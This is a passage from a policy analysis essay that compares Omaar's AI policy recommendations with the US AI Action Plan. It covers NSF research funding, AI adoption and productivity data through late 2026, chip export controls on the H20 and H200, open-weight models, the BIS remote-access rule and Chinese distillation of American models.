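Research funding at NSF, the model for that foundation, fell in real terms. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, finds that Congress gave NSF's research account the same $7,176.5 million in fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within that total, the directorate meant to turn research into technology grew by 46%, to $901 million. The six older research directorates, which include computer science, lost a combined $860 million, or 16%. Omaar had wanted more attention to practical use, but she hadn't asked for cuts to basic research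 to pay for it.

NSF withheld $1.4 billion of this money over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, rather than spending it as Congress intended, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. A data foundation built along the same lines could have had its money withheld too. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators proposed a modest increase for NSF for fiscal 2027, while the House did not, and that the funding deadline is 11 December.

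### What the Action Plan took up

In the text reproduced by AGORA, the administration, like Omaar, identified the main obstacle as "limited and slow adoption", not a shortage of models, and called for a "try-first" culture. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would set up sites where companies could test AI tools if they shared the results. NIST would convene groups in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop standards and measure how much AI raises productivity. These measures are similar to Omaar's sector strategies but don't include her grand challenges.

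Officials gave the coordinating job to the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council, which brings together the agencies' heads of AI, rather than to the National AI Initiative Office. CDT had asked them to keep the council. The council deals with the government's own use of AI, so it can't easily encourage private companies, which was the other half of the job Omaar had in mind.

Under the plan, the General Services Administration would build a procurement "toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models. It opened one such service, USAi, in August 2025. This makes buying easier for agencies, but it doesn't supply contract terms, and small vendors still have to get their products included. The plan also limited federal contracts for the most advanced language models to developers who ensure that their systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", so vendors have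 to demonstrate this as well.

The Action Plan proposed quality standards for scientific data, secure computing facilities for restricted federal data, an online portal, and a rule that federally funded researchers disclose non-sensitive datasets used by their AI models, but it did not propose a data foundation. Most of these measures would improve access to existing data, the same focus Omaar had criticised in the British library. The clearest exception was a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, which the plan only promised to "explore". In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build the Genesis Mission, a research platform that draws on federal scientific datasets.

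### Adoption and output by late 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary greatly because researchers ask different people and count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the official survey with payments data from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives more recent official figures, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives.

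| Source | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, relayed by Kent Applied | US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Ramp, relayed by Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's transaction data | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use by the firm | 69%, published February 2026 |
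| McKinsey, relayed by Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole, because Ramp's figure covers only the firms in its own data and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census share had risen from 17.3% in November 2025. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because until then the bureau had asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence".

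AI use among firms grew by about 40% in under a year. By the Wilson Center's count, agencies had completed few of the Action Plan's measures by late August 2026, so the plan probably caused little of that growth. This counts against Omaar's view that adoption needed a deliberate push from government. Health care, which officials had singled out as slow to adopt AI, was above the average at 27.6%. Firm size mattered more. Willison's chart shows about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

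Much of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the American firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, though they expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three.

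National figures are consistent with that. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes older than generative AI. They judge AI's own effect small so far, but expect it to become large. The clearest early sign is in the information sector, where productivity has grown unusually fast since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause, but software and media companies can change how they work more easily than a hospital can. If AI caused the growth, that supports Omaar's argument that rebuilding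 the systems around the technology is the harder job.

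## Export controls, open models and competition with China

Omaar feared that American companies were losing customers abroad as well as adopting AI too slowly at home. She partly blamed export controls, which require a licence to sell certain technology to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China since October 2022. In her third recommendation, Omaar proposed keeping "targeted" restrictions, even if they did no more than hinder China, but giving priority to increasing American AI firms' share of the world market.

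Officials had designed the export controls to stop China from training frontier models by denying it the fastest chips. Omaar argued that by 2025 progress also depended on inference, because reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents may run for hours. She argued that inference needs less raw computing power, so China could manage with its stockpile of older chips and with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. Meanwhile, US chipmakers were losing one of their largest markets and Chinese firms were building replacements. If this continued, she wrote, the controls would have "done more harm than good".

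### Memory and the H20

A language model writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from all the earlier tokens. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an article that Omaar cited for the chip's performance, explains that this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a single user, the time per token is then roughly

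$$t \approx \frac{W + C}{B}$$

$W$ is the size of the parameters, $C$ is the size of the cache, and $B$ is the memory bandwidth, or how fast the chip can read from memory. A faster processor doesn't reduce $t$, and $C$ grows with every token. In training, the chip has the whole text in advance and can process its tokens in parallel, so it does far more arithmetic for each read. Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their computing capacity when generating text and 30% to 50% in training.

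The H20 has less computing power than Nvidia's H100, which the US doesn't allow China to buy, but better memory:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.4 TB per second |
| Peak tokens per second | 20% higher | Baseline |
| Delay between tokens, few users at once | 25% lower | Baseline |

The 18% difference in bandwidth alone could account for most of the H20's 20% advantage in speed. But the advantage holds only while memory is the bottleneck. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by over 90%, which makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic, where the H100 is better. Omaar's claim is therefore strongest for long documents and long chains of reasoning.

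Somala agreed with Omaar about inference but concluded that the US should stop selling the H20. Export controls take one or two years to have their full effect because buyers stock up beforehand. Chinese companies stocked up on the H800, another chip Nvidia had designed around the rules, before BIS restricted it in October 2023. Older chips stay useful for inference longer than for training, so each year of H20 sales would weaken a later ban. Omaar named Somala's article in a footnote but didn't answer its argument. The H20 showed a gap in the controls, and she needed some reason to think that closing it would do more harm than good.

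### Fewer controls or more?

Omaar wrote that the controls don't "meaningfully slow China's progress", then asked BIS to extend them. She wanted restrictions on components and advanced packaging materials, on any technology that uses American intellectual property wherever it is made, and on suppliers who help Chinese firms get around the rules. She noted that Chinese chipmakers still bought high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and manufacturing tools from the Netherlands and Japan, and that some obtained restricted equipment through intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia.

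The two positions are consistent if she wanted a few controls that BIS could enforce. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking tools would be easier to enforce than controls on chips, because only a handful of companies make those tools, while smugglers can resell finished chips through many countries. The US could then sell China more chips while making it harder for China to produce its own, which would protect both American sales and the American lead.

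The phrase "any technology using American IP" could cover much of the chip industry in allied countries. Foreign suppliers would have a reason to remove American technology from their products, and American firms would lose some of the market share Omaar wanted to expand. Blocking sales of high-bandwidth memory while allowing the H20 would still deliver that memory to China, because each H20 contains 96 GB of it. Omaar never said whether BIS should restrict the H20.

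She also warned that without the extra measures China would keep stockpiling hardware. That implies better controls would slow China down, which is close to Somala's view. Her complaint is more convincing as criticism of how officials drew up the controls than as an argument against controlling chips.

### What other respondents wanted

Most respondents who discussed export controls wanted them to be stricter or more effective, as did the authors of a majority of the 194 recommendations on the subject in IFP's database. Some respondents asked for new limits on inference chips such as the H20, and for features that would reveal a chip's location. Many others wanted simpler licensing for trusted partners.

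In the submissions that Just Security quoted, Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. CNAS asked for a larger BIS budget and quarterly instead of annual reviews of the controls. Google supported more resources for BIS but objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Google said the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries and move more countries into the top one.

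Georgetown's CSET made perhaps the most useful suggestion, that BIS should regularly assess how its export controls had affected China's AI and chip industries. Omaar and her opponents both made claims about those effects without such an assessment.

### Africa and open-weight models

The seventh recommendation was about countries that might buy from either the US or China. Omaar thought the US was losing to China in Africa, where the US had offered "vague commitments and diplomatic statements" while China had taken "concrete action". Her main example was an AI agreement that China and the African Union reached in April 2024, with pledges of investment in research, training and digital infrastructure. In a footnote she called it a "policy statement", and she gave no figure for what China had since spent, so the agreement is weak evidence that China had done more than make promises.

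Omaar proposed partnerships like the US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, which she credited with removing regulatory obstacles and encouraging companies to work together. But that initiative joins two governments, and India has a large software industry to offer. The African Union has 55 member states with their own laws and budgets, and Omaar didn't say which of them to start with or who would pay.

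The other half of the recommendation concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Omaar said DeepSeek's models were already a "preferred choice" for many African developers, though she cited no survey. She wanted the US government to keep resisting undue restrictions on open-weight models so that American ones would spread and build lasting ties.

Free models don't obviously create such ties, since a developer can keep using a downloaded model without contacting the company that made it, or switch to a rival's. CSET described a better mechanism, in which people who start with a free American model may go on to pay for American cloud services and business subscriptions. CDT added that if the US stifled its own open models, much of the world would probably build on models from authoritarian governments. CNAS suggested releasing versions of Chinese models with the censorship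 removed.

Omaar left out a drawback of openness. Somala pointed out that Chinese developers can download American models too, so releasing one that is better than anything China has gives away part of the American lead. The policy makes most sense for models at or below the level Chinese companies have already reached.

### Exports and enforcement in the Action Plan

The administration adopted both of Omaar's aims, selling more abroad and closing gaps in the controls. The plan, as reproduced by AGORA, called for the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages combining chips, models, software and applications. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange the deals. The plan set no target for the number of deals or market share, so officials could count almost any sale as a success.

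The plan directed officials to explore location checks on advanced chips to help enforce export controls, and to work with intelligence agencies to find where smugglers were diverting the chips. It also called for new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, similar to Omaar's request on components. If allies sold China what American firms could not, the plan said the US should consider tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. This resembles her proposal on intellectual property, but under the plan the US would first seek the allies' agreement.

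None of the plan's three pillars mentions Africa. The plan offers the export packages to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which could include African countries, but it contains nothing like the regional partnership Omaar wanted.

Officials did agree with Omaar that open-weight models have "geostrategic value", but their measures were mostly domestic, such as cheaper computing for start-ups and academics and help for small businesses adopting the models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese. Amazon released Ergo that December as an American alternative, but The Rundown AI reported that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. Omaar was right to worry about this competition, but resisting restrictions was not enough to win it, because American companies also have to want to give their best models away.

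### From the H20 to the remote-access rule

A month after Omaar wrote, the administration halted H20 exports, as Somala had wanted. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it reversed the decision three months later. That same month, it published a plan to deny rivals advanced computing. By August it had attached a 15% fee to the exports, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

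The sales did not recover. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported in November that Nvidia said its data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil" in the third quarter.

Officials then began to approve a more powerful chip, the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, they approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

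The records label these permissions "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then the Chinese government was also limiting sales. It let in the first H200s that August under case-by-case import licences, after domestic chips had taken much of the market, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

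Omaar's prediction that American chipmakers would lose the Chinese market has largely come true. Her remedy looks weaker, because the customers did not return when the controls were relaxed. She could plausibly reply that years of American restrictions had led Beijing to avoid depending on Nvidia, but China had its own reasons to want a chip industry.

The loss has not visibly damaged Nvidia as a whole either. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. The company might have earned still more if it could sell freely in China, but its sales show no sign of the declining global position that Omaar had warned of.

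In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries, and a new rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide these companies with large amounts of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s at Nvidia's published speeds, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Google had opposed.

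Omaar wanted BIS to close this kind of loophole and used Malaysia as her example. But closing it also conflicts with her priority of winning markets. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese companies' attempts to buy American chips are the best evidence that export controls have worked. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce its own in large numbers. Applications for 3.4 million American chips in six months suggest that Chinese chips were not yet a full substitute. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 doesn't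 prove that the controls failed because, in line with Somala's point about delays, its engineers could still use chips that Chinese firms had bought before the rules tightened.

However, China's best models were only some months behind America's in late 2026, after four years of controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China anyway. Chinese engineers have also learned to get more out of limited hardware. According to Somala, DeepSeek got Huawei's Ascend 910C chip to 60% of the H100's inference performance. Controls may also have helped Huawei by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy its chips.

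The two sides are partly measuring different things. The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but they haven't kept them far behind the frontier. Omaar's "meaningfully" could refer to either effect. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their makers could have bought all the chips they wanted, so a small gap doesn't prove that the controls achieved nothing.

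Distillation complicates the comparison further. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies in September 2026 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

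Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap with American AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in saying so, because it would mean that the chip controls were working and that China was catching up by other means. If the official is right, tighter limits on hardware would help only indirectly, because Chinese companies need chips to train and run a distilled model but can collect the American models' answers over the internet. Omaar's proposals on chips, components and suppliers did not address distillation.
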